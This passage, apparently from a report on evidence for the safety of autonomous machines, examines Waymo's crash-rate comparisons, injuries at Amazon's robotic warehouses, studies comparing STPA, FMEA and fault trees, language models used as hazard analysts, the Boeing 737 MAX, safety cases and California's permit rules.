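| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All areas | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The human rates differ much more between cities than Waymo's do, so the overall reduction depends heavily on where the cars drive. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but more than half of the crashes that human drivers would have had. Without San Francisco, the reduction would be about 73%. That is still large, but if a company moved most of its cars from San Francisco to Phoenix, its overall reduction could fall even if the cars drove as well as before.

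### Which human drivers?

The human benchmark is an estimate. By a federal estimate, drivers do not report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo also finds an 82% reduction in airbag crashes, where it makes no such correction. It adjusts the benchmark to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but lacks the data to adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

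The average driver is also a fairly low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and old cars without modern safety features. The standard changes over time too. Kalra and Paddock point out that American deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicles.

Insurance claims allow a partial comparison with newer cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re that covered 25.3 million Waymo miles. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for all drivers, and bodily injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with recent models only, they were 86% and 90% lower, so vehicle age explains little of the difference. There is no comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because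 nobody knows how many miles they drive.

Another difference is that a driverless taxi often has nobody in it to injure. This does spare people from injury, but it is not evidence of better driving. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among crashes above a severity threshold, somebody was injured in 28% of the driverless ones and 66% of the human ones. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the 28% rose to 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. These are shares of crashes, not rates per mile, so subtracting 42% from Waymo's result would be wrong. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its airbag result is about as good.

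### A check from outside the company

In *Rise of the machines*, a study for IIHS, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. Counting only the incidents that met this standard, Waymo's driverless cars had a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas from 2021 to 2024.

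The IIHS summary *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an 81% reduction in injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure. The comparison covers about 50 million driverless miles but only 64 police-reportable crashes, so the results for single cities are less certain. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports a much larger reduction in San Francisco, 90%, but that figure covers different years and includes only crashes with injuries.

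Some of the remaining biases probably make Waymo's crash record look worse than it is. IIHS notes that companies are more likely than private drivers to report every qualifying crash, and that minor impacts can damage a driverless car's expensive sensors. Jang found that a tow is a poor sign of a severe crash, because operators also tow cars that are barely damaged but cannot resume driving themselves.

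The check is not fully independent, because Waymo supplies the mileage and the companies write the crash reports. Jang's study suggests that a report's wording can affect how a crash is classified. Jang used a language model to determine from the reports which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact areas showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other, but the model identified only seven of these, apparently because it followed the operator's account. Human readers may do better, but Teoh and colleagues say that reading reports by hand will not be sustainable as fleets grow. No other company publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors.

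Despite these reservations, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on city streets than average human drivers do. The case for hazard analysis should not depend on this being false.

### How a good average can hide a recurring hazard

A fleet can have an excellent average and still repeat the same dangerous mistake. Suppose a software fault had led to five more injury crashes in Waymo's record, all involving children getting off school buses. The total would rise from about 183 to 188, and the reduction would fall from 82.1% to 81.6%, which still rounds to 82%. Parents and regulators would rightly regard five such crashes as a serious defect.

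Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of the injury crashes its cars still have, and the Waymo was probably the car in front in most of them. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, while other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often. An engineer looking for the next improvement would learn more from these figures than from the overall 82%, although Waymo's crash types do not include one for school buses.

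The record also leaves out some hazards completely. Waymo counts a crash only if something touches its car, so a car that passes a school bus or enters a closed lane without hitting anything does not appear, however close it comes to a child or a road worker. The comparison also excludes freeways, where Waymo's mileage is still limited, so it leaves out all the freeway entries that led to two recalls in 2026.

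Finally, Waymo combines the miles driven by all its software versions. It reported 82% fewer injury crashes after about 170 million miles, more than 220 million, and 271 million. This stability is reassuring, but a cumulative average changes slowly. If the injury crash rate had doubled over the latest 51 million miles, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to about 79%. Charting the rate for each quarter or major release would show such a change much sooner.

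Waymo correctly says that dividing the miles into smaller groups would make each result less certain. It also says that the crash record is not meant to determine whether a new release is safe enough. The company decides that through a separate assessment before each release, then uses the record to check whether the assessment was sound. So Waymo does not treat its crash record as a substitute for analysing what a new version might do.

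### What simulation adds

Engineers can compare two releases in a simulator without waiting for either one to hurt somebody. They can put both through the same near miss, change the light or the speed of the other car, and repeat the test a million times without danger. If a release fails in none of a million independent runs, the formula gives an upper bound of about three in a million on its failure rate, but only for the simulated conditions.

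To find out how well the results carry over, engineers have to compare the simulator with real events. They can stage an encounter on a track, recreate it virtually, and check when each car detected the pedestrian, how hard it braked and how close it came. They should do this with events that nobody used to tune the simulator, for the same reason that a learned component needs independent test data. Suppose, in an invented example, that a team compares 200 track runs with their virtual copies:

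| | Real car hit the dummy | Real car missed the dummy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car hit the dummy | 12 | 6 |
| Simulated car missed the dummy | 8 | 174 |

The simulator gave the right outcome in 186 of 200 runs (93%), but it failed to predict eight of the 20 real collisions (40%), and those are the runs that matter most. A team that looked only at overall agreement would trust the simulator too much. If all eight missed collisions happened on a wet surface, the team would know what to correct and which simulated results to disregard until the correction was made.

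A simulator may also be accurate about one part of the car and wrong about another. Modelling how brakes slow a car of known weight is much easier than modelling how headlights reflect off a moving strip of fabric. Some simulations leave out the sensors and give the driving software a perfect list of nearby objects. Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash assumed ideal sensors, so it tested how the factory braking system would respond to the woman, not whether its sensors would have detected her in the dark.

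Simulation can also provide some evidence about deaths, which are too rare to measure reliably from Waymo's mileage. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of a driver. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced a driver who had to respond. The second result is more impressive, because a car can avoid many crashes of the first kind by obeying the speed limit and staying in its lane. But crashes that people caused don't include mistakes that only a driverless car would make, such as pulling over with a pedestrian underneath.

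### The injuries at Amazon's robotic warehouses

Crash records cover injuries from impacts, but a machine can also injure people by changing how they work. In a study published in the labour research journal ILR Review in April 2025, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran compared Amazon warehouses that used robots with conventional ones. The robotic sites had 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones. The study drew partly on records of more than 150 warehouses from 2016 to 2019, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026), so it does not describe Amazon's current robots.

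George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) defines severe injuries as those that made people miss work, such as broken bones. Non-severe injuries, such as sprains and repetitive-motion problems, often led to lighter duties and can still be painful and lasting. Together, the two percentages mean more injuries overall only if conventional warehouses have more than about one non-severe injury for every two severe ones.

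How a study defines a serious injury can even reverse its conclusion. The news organisation Reveal had earlier obtained internal Amazon records for a similar number of warehouses over the same years, and reported higher injury rates at the robotic sites, according to The Verge's *Internal documents show automated Amazon warehouses have higher injury rates*. Reveal counted an injury as serious if it led to days off work or restricted duties, but the later study would have classed many of these injuries as non-severe.

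The researchers attribute the rise in non-severe injuries to the pace of work. Robots that carry shelves to workers save them a lot of walking and heavy lifting, which probably explains the drop in severe injuries. But the workers then repeat the same few movements faster. In online posts, employees at robotic sites described the job as less exhausting but reported targets sometimes two to three times higher. The Verge reports a larger increase, from about 100 items an hour to 400. The rise in non-severe injuries was particularly sharp during busy periods such as Prime Day, which fits this explanation well.

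The evidence is not conclusive. Nobody verified the online posts, and robotic warehouses may differ from conventional ones in ways the comparison did not capture. Some support comes from Amazon's own research, which a Senate committee reported had linked the speed of work to injuries, according to Engadget's *Amazon ignored internal studies on injuries, Senate investigation claims*. Amazon said the committee had used outdated documents from 2020 and 2021. It also says its worldwide rate of recordable incidents improved by 43% from 2019 to 2025, IBTimes UK reports, but that figure does not separate robotic warehouses from conventional ones.

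If the explanation is right, robots contributed to these injuries while doing their job well. A software test would show that the robot brought the right shelf on time and touched nobody, and a faster robot would get a better score. A record of collisions would show nothing wrong either. A hazard analysis could also miss the problem. In Negri's analysis of a warehouse robot, the constraints that directly protect workers concern the robot's distance and speed, not the number of items a person must pick per hour. Analysts using STPA could treat the manager who sets that number as a controller, provided they had included strained wrists and backs among the losses. At Amazon, the pattern was found in the injury records.

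## How well hazard analysis works, and how it fails

If a hazard analysis can overlook the strained wrists of warehouse workers, the people who recommend it should provide the same evidence that they demand of software teams. The most convincing test would be to compare the causes that analysts named before a machine went into service with what went wrong over its lifetime. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) describes such studies as one way to assess a method, but notes that researchers often compare methods with each other instead. Comparing methods can show which one gives a longer or more varied list of causes, but not which causes they all miss.

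### Three methods in the hands of students

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA, FMEA and fault trees as used by 21 students, most of whom had little experience of safety analysis. The students worked in three groups of seven on the software of a train door, an anti-lock braking system and the aircraft collision-avoidance system TCAS. Each group used a different method on each system, and no two groups used the same method on the same system. After two hours of training in a method, a group had two hours to write down safety requirements.

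| Average over the three systems | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Recall" of safety requirements | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Types of requirement covered | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Time taken | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. The differences in recall were statistically significant, but "recall" has an unusual meaning here. Nobody knew the true set of requirements, so Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided the number of requirements each method produced by the number all three produced together. The three averages add up to exactly 100%, which can happen only if no two groups wrote the same requirement or if the total counts duplicates separately. Either way, the figure is each method's share of all the requirements written. If the FMEA groups had written more, STPA's "recall" would have fallen even with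 its own lists unchanged.

The measure of variety may favour STPA, because Abdulkhaleq and Wagner sorted the requirements into types partly by using Leveson's scheme of control flaws, and she built STPA on the same ideas. On the other hand, the STPA groups used nearly all of their two hours, so some may have run out of time. They also produced slightly more requirements per minute than the FMEA groups, though with only three reports per method, the difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment is decent evidence that beginners write down more requirements with STPA, but it does not show that those requirements would prevent more injuries.

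### Two analysts and one braking system

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, got a much closer result. The system they studied warns a driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not respond. One researcher analysed it with STPA, and another, who had not read the first analysis, used FMEA. They later estimated that they had taken about the same time. The STPA analyst found 22 hazards and the FMEA analyst found 21.

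The researchers then matched the two lists. Thirteen of the FMEA entries corresponded to 11 of the STPA ones, because the analysts sometimes divided the same hazard differently. Of the 30 distinct hazards on the two lists, the STPA analyst missed eight and the FMEA analyst missed 11. (The study's text gives the last number as nine, but its matching table and percentages fit 11.) The STPA analysis gave more detailed causes, while the FMEA ranked its entries by risk.

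Some results go against the methods' reputations. *Research on functional safety design for passenger vehicles based on STPA* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2026), by engineers at the Chinese carmaker BYD, lists attention to cyberattacks as a feature of STPA that FMEA, HAZOP and fault trees lack. But in the braking study, only the FMEA analyst listed an attacker who poses as a measuring device. One case does not overturn a general rule, but it suggests that a good analyst can use a method to find hazards well outside its usual scope.

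Neither analyst listed any hazards from human error, though two seem fairly obvious: the driver may ignore the system's warning, or may stop watching the road because the car will brake anyway. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that the omission is due to the system involving too little human input. That is not very convincing, since the system warns the driver and waits for a reaction.

Other comparisons are more favorable to STPA. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favors it over functional hazard analysis, which is also common for software-heavy systems. Sulaman and colleagues describe an STPA of a procedure for changing altitude over oceans that found 19 safety requirements missing from the official documents. They also point out that people involved in developing STPA carried out earlier comparisons of this kind. That does not invalidate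 the 19 requirements, but a second team will usually find something the first overlooked, whatever method it uses. In *A controlled experiment on component fault trees*, 18 participants from industry and academia tried ordinary fault trees and a newer variant, and the number of correct solutions did not differ significantly.

None of this is a strong reason to choose one method and drop the rest. The German car industry's guide, VDA's *TRS Yellow Volume* (2025), covers FMEA, fault trees, HAZOP and STPA, which seems right.

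### Estimating what both analysts missed

No analysis can show that it is complete. That is the most basic objection to hazard analysis, and it is correct. But two independent lists allow a rough estimate of what is missing, by the same reasoning that biologists use to count fish in a lake. The FMEA analyst found 11 of the 22 hazards on the STPA list, or half. If the FMEA analyst also found half of all the hazards there are, and the combined list credits that analyst with 19, the total is

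22 × 19 / 11 = 38.

The two analysts found 30 of the estimated 38 hazards, so about eight would still be missing. The estimate assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find and that the lists are independent. Obvious hazards tend to appear on both lists, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Methods that direct attention to different things have the opposite effect. The estimate is therefore very rough, but a team whose two lists barely overlap has good reason to keep looking.

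Testing cannot show that every hazard has been found either. The practical response is to treat the hazard list as unfinished after release and check each incident in the fleet's records against it. A company that did this for several years would have a lifetime comparison of listed hazards with actual incidents, which researchers lack.

A second objection is that analysts disagree. Sulaman and colleagues had one analyst per method, so their study can't separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. Disagreement about ratings is more serious than disagreement about which hazards exist, because a team can merge lists of hazards, but a rating determines how much work a hazard gets.

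The best evidence on ratings is fairly reassuring. For *SAFARI* (2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues assembled 3,000 hazard assessments from industrial car projects and had two safety engineers review each one. The reviewers agreed on about 90% of the entries, and a senior engineer settled the rest. But they had trained together on the definitions and were reviewing other people's analyses, which probably raised their agreement. And if the 90% applied separately to severity, exposure and controllability, and disagreements were independent, the reviewers would agree on all three in only about 73% of cases (0.9³).

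### Adapting STPA to AI

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three AI systems, including a model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies and one that generates pictures from text. They found that the steps carried over with few changes, and wrote a guideline called PHASE for people with no training in system safety. Their evidence is mainly their own reflections on the work, plus comments from four people who tried an early draft of PHASE. It shows that STPA can be done on such systems, but not that it finds more of the harms that later occur.

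Later work has had to change the method more. Senczyszyn and colleagues rely on experiments with their delivery drone for much of their reasoning about causes, and they propose using the weaknesses they find to guide further training. If the drone lands badly in wind, for instance, engineers can add windier landings to its training or penalise hard touchdowns. People still have to interpret the results.

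The effort hazard analysis takes is a recurring problem. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), researchers wanted members of outside groups to take part in an STPA of public algorithms. Because the method is complex, they asked participants only to help map the system and did the rest themselves. Outsiders may well know about harms that engineers don't, so it is a pity to leave them out when the hazards are identified.

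*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) treats it as an open question whether STAMP, the theory behind STPA, is as useful for AI systems that developers specify through examples as for systems they specify through procedures. It also warns that a hazard analysis is valid only within the boundary set for it, and that the more detailed the analysis is within that boundary, the more easily people take it as proof of safety. Hazard analysts are no less prone to this mistake than release boards that treat a full set of software passes as proof.

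### Language models as analysts

A language model could reduce the effort that hazard analysis takes. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used GPT-4o to help with an STPA of a simple app that recommends hiking trails. The model worked through 145 losses within a few minutes, for less than two dollars, and produced 1,159 hazards, which the researchers and the model merged into 50.

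One of the 50 hazards was that the app recommends trails during dangerous conditions, which could kill a hiker. Another was that the system lacks a central dashboard, which is closer to a missing feature than a danger. The researchers then designed safeguards for three hazards: poor personalisation, the missing dashboard, and users' inability to withdraw consent. This was a legitimate choice, because they were illustrating a method and wanted to cover more than physical injury. But a busy team with 50 hazards that appear equally important could just as easily put off dealing with the dangerous trail recommendations.

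A single example also cannot show how often a model misses something that an expert would name. Wu and colleagues ran a much larger test, in which every case concerned the same malfunction, a car that produces drive force nobody asked for. Nine language models received descriptions of the road, weather, speeds and people nearby, and had to describe and then rate the hazard. Another model scored the hazard descriptions against the experts' answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

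The models were very good at naming who was at risk, with most scores above 0.9. The best score for describing the chain of events that makes a scenario dangerous was only 0.20. The descriptions often sounded plausible but left out circumstances that mattered, such as where another vehicle was.

The models' ratings were worse than their prose. Wu and colleagues measured the ratings with a score that has a maximum of 1 and gives rare and common safety levels equal weight. The best model scored 0.26 for the final integrity level. The models were particularly weak at rating controllability, perhaps because it requires judging what a surprised driver can do in a second or two.

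It also matters whether a model rates a hazard too high or too low. Given a few worked examples, the models assigned the label QM, which calls for no special safety work, to 14.9% of the cases that experts had placed in levels A to C. When the prompt also told them to reason step by step, the share rose to 41.0%. For level C, the highest in the dataset, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. Yet the same instruction raised one model's overall accuracy from 24% to 53%, the best result. QM is common in the dataset, so a model can gain accuracy by assigning it more often, even to cases where the car might kill someone. Newer models may do better, but a team should not judge them by overall accuracy.

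*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a language-model analysis tool and finds hazards in the tool itself. Somebody might manipulate the analysis by tampering with the description of the machine, or the tool might email a report with unresolved errors.

For now, a language model seems most useful as an additional analyst who suggests hazards, while people do the ratings. The engineers should write their own list before reading the model's. Otherwise the two lists are not independent, and the overlap between them is little help in judging what both have missed.

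### When the list gets too long

Easily generated suggestions also add to the number of items someone must review, which can already be large. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) warns that the number of items in an STPA can grow exponentially. Suppose a robot has ten commands, each of which can be unsafe in four ways, and its surroundings have five conditions that are either present or absent, such as a wet floor. There are then 10 × 4 × 2⁵ = 1,280 combinations. With ten conditions, there are 40,960. Most will be harmless or nearly identical to others, and someone has to find the few that are not.

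Zhong and colleagues rate unsafe commands for severity, exposure and controllability, and look for causes only where the ratings justify it. Some such filter is unavoidable, but a rating that is too low removes a command from the analysis before anyone has asked what could cause it.

Multiplying scores can also make a severe hazard look minor. In the braking study, the FMEA analyst scored each entry from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection. A failure to hand the brakes back to the driver scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80. The attacker posing as a measuring device scored 5 × 1 × 3 = 15, although the severity was the same. Sulaman and colleagues concede that the number can mislead. A simple precaution is to keep a separate short list of everything that could kill someone, whatever its score, and have a senior engineer read all of it.

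### The Boeing 737 MAX

Commercial aviation requires hazard analysis and has very few fatal accidents per flight, which supporters of the method often cite in its favor. But airlines also train their pilots thoroughly, inspect their aircraft and learn from public accident reports, so nobody can say how much hazard analysis contributes to the low accident rate. The clearest recent example of a hazard analysis that failed also comes from aviation.

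Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and one in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. The flight-control software involved, called MCAS, was not AI. It followed fixed rules, so the failure cannot be blamed on a learned component. MCAS was meant to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s when the nose was high. If a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In both accidents that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

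Boeing had considered the possibility that MCAS would act when it should not. According to the final report of KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, Boeing rated this as "major" in normal flight, two steps below "catastrophic". American certification rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophic outcome, but with the lower rating Boeing could accept a single sensor.

The rating depended on pilots recognising the problem and correcting it promptly. In a 2019 report on the assumptions behind the assessment, the NTSB found that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by reproducing the stabiliser's movement but not the sensor fault that could cause it. The test pilots therefore did not face the other effects of a false reading, which in the accidents included a shaking control column and warnings about speed and altitude. KNKT concluded that Boeing's assumptions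 about pilots were wrong, although they were consistent with industry guidelines.

Boeing also changed the design, raising the limit on each MCAS movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees so that the software could also work at lower speeds. The US transport department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certification documents detailing this change. Some of the FAA's test pilots and engineers knew about it, but key certification engineers did not, so in STPA terms the regulator was a controller with an outdated process model.

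Boeing had some evidence against the assumptions. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. The usual assumption was that pilots would respond in about four seconds. In 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

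Like the experts who reviewed Mars Polar Lander, Boeing's people had identified the right hazard but accepted weak evidence that it was under control. STPA might have helped, but they had already got roughly as far as an STPA analyst would by asking when a nose-down command is dangerous and what could make the software give one at the wrong time. They most needed a realistic test in which ordinary airline pilots faced the sensor fault and all the alarms.

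After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody corrected MCAS. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and told airlines to remind pilots of the emergency procedure. The second crash came less than five months after the first. Boeing's eventual redesign compares both sensors and lets MCAS activate only once each time the nose really is too high, so it depends less on pilots reacting quickly.

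### Ratings under a deadline

The 737 MAX also supports the suspicion that companies adjust their hazard ratings to suit a schedule. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their pilots to the new model without simulator training. The House committee published internal notes from 2013 in which employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and training. The people who assessed the hazard worked for a company that would benefit from a lower severity rating, though the investigations do not establish that anyone lowered the rating for this reason.

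Carmakers' ratings are open to the same pressure, because a small change in one rating can have a large effect. An event rated 3 for severity, 2 for exposure and 2 for controllability only just reaches level A. If someone argues that drivers could handle it a little more easily, it drops to QM. Each step of such an argument can sound reasonable, and the engineer making it may believe it.

Making the ratings harder to skew is a better solution than abolishing them, since a team without ratings would still have to decide what to work on first, only less openly. Someone who is not responsible for meeting the launch date can set or at least review the ratings. The team can recalculate each level with every rating one step worse, and collect better evidence wherever the result changes. When a rating relies on a person's reaction, the team can measure that reaction, as Boeing could have done with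 airline pilots.

A related complaint is that hazard analysis turns into paperwork. AECL's fault tree for the Therac-25, which included unexplained probabilities, is an example. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* reports that such methods often take too much time and paperwork to be practical for teams that develop machine-learning products. An analysis that nobody uses is worse than none if it leads managers to believe the danger is under control.

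A manager can find out fairly quickly whether a hazard analysis was more than paperwork by asking the team what the analysis changed. A useful one will have led to specific changes, such as a lower speed limit, a second sensor, a new track test or a ban on using a particular road. If a long analysis of a new machine changed nothing, the design may have been excellent from the start, but more likely the team wrote the analysis after making all the decisions.

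## Deciding whether to deploy: safety cases, standards and permits

Even after a hazard analysis has changed the design, somebody has to decide whether the machine may start work. A manager could read the hazard analysis, the test and trial results and the field data and still not know whether every serious danger has been addressed.

A *safety case* joins them into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Take the part of a delivery robot's safety case that deals with one pedestrian crossing:

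- **Claim:** The robot does not enter this crossing against a red light.
- **Argument:** The robot recognises the signal in two independent ways and stays on the kerb if they disagree.
- **Evidence:** Test scores, records of supervised crossings and an inspection of the junction.
- **Assumptions:** The light sensor works, and nothing behind the signal looks like a green light.
- **Conditions for withdrawal:** The company stops using the crossing if a robot enters on red or a sensor fails its check.

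Writing down the assumption about the sensor should lead someone to ask who checks it and how often. Asking that would have been useful in Tallinn. Hawkins and McDermid (2026), in *Assuring the safe deployment of AI-enabled robotics in industrial contexts*, recommend a single safety case that covers ethics, system-level safety engineering and the assurance of the AI. A single case makes it easier to notice when two teams are each relying on the other's safeguard.

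### Ten robots at a hospital

In this invented example, a company wants to use its delivery robots at a hospital after a year of good results in a flat city district. Its main claim is that up to ten robots, running one named software version, can carry parcels on the hospital's mapped paths between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m., except on ice, without unreasonable risk of injury to anyone there. The hazard analysis of the site breaks this claim into smaller ones.

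| Claim | What software tests can support | What else the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stays in the mapped area and runs only the approved version | Nearly all of it | Spot checks of its position between tall buildings |
| The robot does not enter the ambulance road when a vehicle is coming | It detects vehicles in recorded and simulated scenes | Site inspection of sight lines, and supervised crossings by day and night |
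| The robot stops before it touches anyone | The stop command comes in time | Braking trials with a full load on the steepest ramp, dry and wet |
| Patients on crutches or in wheelchairs can get past | It detects these patients about as well as others | Site inspection of path widths, and trials with volunteers |
| A stopped robot does not obstruct an emergency | It selects a permitted place to stop | Site inspection of exits and ambulance bays, and a timed drill in removing a robot |
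| Sensors and brakes stay as good as they were in the trials | The self-check detects simulated faults | Daily physical checks, and monitoring of faults across the fleet |

Software tests can nearly establish the claim about the map and the version. They contribute to all the others but cannot establish them.

The ramp shows why. Suppose the robot travels at 1.6 metres per second, takes 0.2 seconds to start braking, and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared on level ground. It then stops within

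1.6 × 0.2 + 1.6² / (2 × 1.5) ≈ 1.2 metres.

On a ramp that drops 8 centimetres per metre, gravity cancels about 0.8 of the 1.5 metres per second squared of braking, and the stopping distance grows to about 2.1 metres. The software is the same as in the flat district and gives the stop command just as promptly. The company could bring the distance back below 1.2 metres by limiting the speed on the ramp to 1.1 metres per second, but somebody has to visit the site and measure the ramp first.

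Trials also provide only limited evidence. If the robots behave correctly in 300 supervised encounters with vehicles on the ambulance road, the company can be 95% confident that they fail in fewer than 1% of such encounters. At 20 encounters a day, that could still mean a failure every five days on average. The company could make a stronger argument by putting a parcel locker on each side of the road and having staff carry parcels across. The robots would then never cross the road, which removes the hazard, so the argument would not depend on how well they detect ambulances.

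The company and the hospital also have to agree on when the robots stop work. They might withdraw all ten after any contact with a person, and close a path to robots as soon as building work starts on it. They might also review the safety case if robots brake hard twice as often as they did in the trials, since that could be a warning before anyone gets hurt. These conditions are easier to agree on before launch, because nobody has to explain an accident then.

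### Arguing for a conclusion

People who argue that their robot is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Leveson has criticised safety cases for inviting this *confirmation bias*. A hazard analyst instead assumes that the machine can hurt someone and looks for how. A neatly organised safety case may even do harm, because it is more persuasive than a stack of test reports whether or not it is correct.

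In September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The defence company BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft, but it did not deal with the danger that led to the fire. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people involved had treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise, assuming the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

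Defenders of safety cases reply that someone independent should challenge the argument. This is sound in principle, but Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod's independent adviser, the company QinetiQ, had not checked BAE's work properly. A reviewer needs time, access to the raw evidence, and the task of finding flaws in the argument. At the hospital, a reviewer might point out that all the braking trials took place in summer, or that no volunteer used a white cane. Some engineers record such objections, which they call *defeaters*, in the safety case itself, along with whether anyone has answered them.

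A company can also test its reviewers by planting errors in a draft. If they find only six out of ten, the absence of other objections is weak evidence that the rest of the draft is correct.

Confirmation bias is not a strong reason to abandon safety cases, because managers who want to launch will favour good news whatever documents they use. Boeing's ratings for MCAS, for example, depended on an optimistic assumption about pilots. A safety case at least puts the argument in writing, so critics can challenge specific claims.

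### Certification and permits in the United States

The US federal government does not approve a car's design before the car goes on sale. Instead, the manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, or gets an exemption (*Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 228.00*). Those standards deal mainly with equipment and crash protection, so certification is little evidence of how well the software drives. NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall later, as it did with the school buses, but by then the cars are on the road.

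States can demand more, but Arizona did not when Uber was testing in Tempe. The NTSB found that the state had no safety-focused process for approving applications to test, and had not developed one in the 20 months since the crash. In letters of 11 December 2019, NTSB (2019) recommended that Arizona require developers to submit an application with a plan for managing the risks of crashes and inattentive operators, and have a group of experts evaluate the application before granting a permit. It also urged NHTSA to require safety self-assessments from developers and to evaluate them continually.

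Such a process would have forced Uber to explain how it kept its operators attentive. It might still not have prevented the crash, because Uber could have described a sensible arrangement in its application and then removed the second operator. The state would also have needed to review that change.

California has gone much further, most recently in rules that its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted on 28 April 2026. Nobody may deploy an autonomous vehicle on a public road until the DMV has approved an application, under its *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations*. Companies must first test with a safety driver and then without one, and complete 50,000 miles in each phase, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

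Waymo's whole fleet covers 50,000 miles in about two hours. If a company drove that far without injuring anyone, it could be 95% confident only that its injury rate was below 6 per 100,000 miles, which is 78 times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. The mileage requirement can expose a system that is obviously not ready. A company needs other evidence to show that a system is safe, and California asks for it in the form of a safety case.

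California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the automated driving system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The evidence must cover broken parts, the safety of the intended function, AI, cybersecurity and operations. These include the subjects of the car standards ISO 26262 (faults), ISO 21448 (insufficiencies in the intended function) and ISO/PAS 8800 (learned components). Companies must also describe how they manage safety risks, with examples of incidents they detected, and give the average and maximum communication delay between the car and its remote assistant.

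Two details weaken this. A company's description "may include" a list of likely hazards, so the rules do not clearly require one. Companies also submit a description of the safety case and its evidence, so the department may have only a summary of an argument it cannot fully check. The department may ask for more information and consult outside experts, but it doesn't have to, whereas the NTSB wanted Arizona to have experts evaluate every application.

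### Which changes reopen California's approval

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists seven changes for which a company needs a new approval:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a top speed more than 15 miles per hour higher
- a new geographic area
- the removal of a restriction, such as one on fog or construction zones
- a new make or model of vehicle
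- different days or hours of operation

For each, the company must submit an updated safety case, and ordinary cars must complete at least 25,000 test miles.

The list would cover a move from city streets to freeways, but not a software release that changed none of the listed items, such as the August 2025 release after which Waymo's cars began passing school buses. It also omits fleet size, although a larger fleet can overwhelm its remote assistants during a power failure. Requiring approval for every release would delay urgent corrections. A better rule might require companies to notify the department when a release affects a claim in the safety case, and to attach their analysis of the change.

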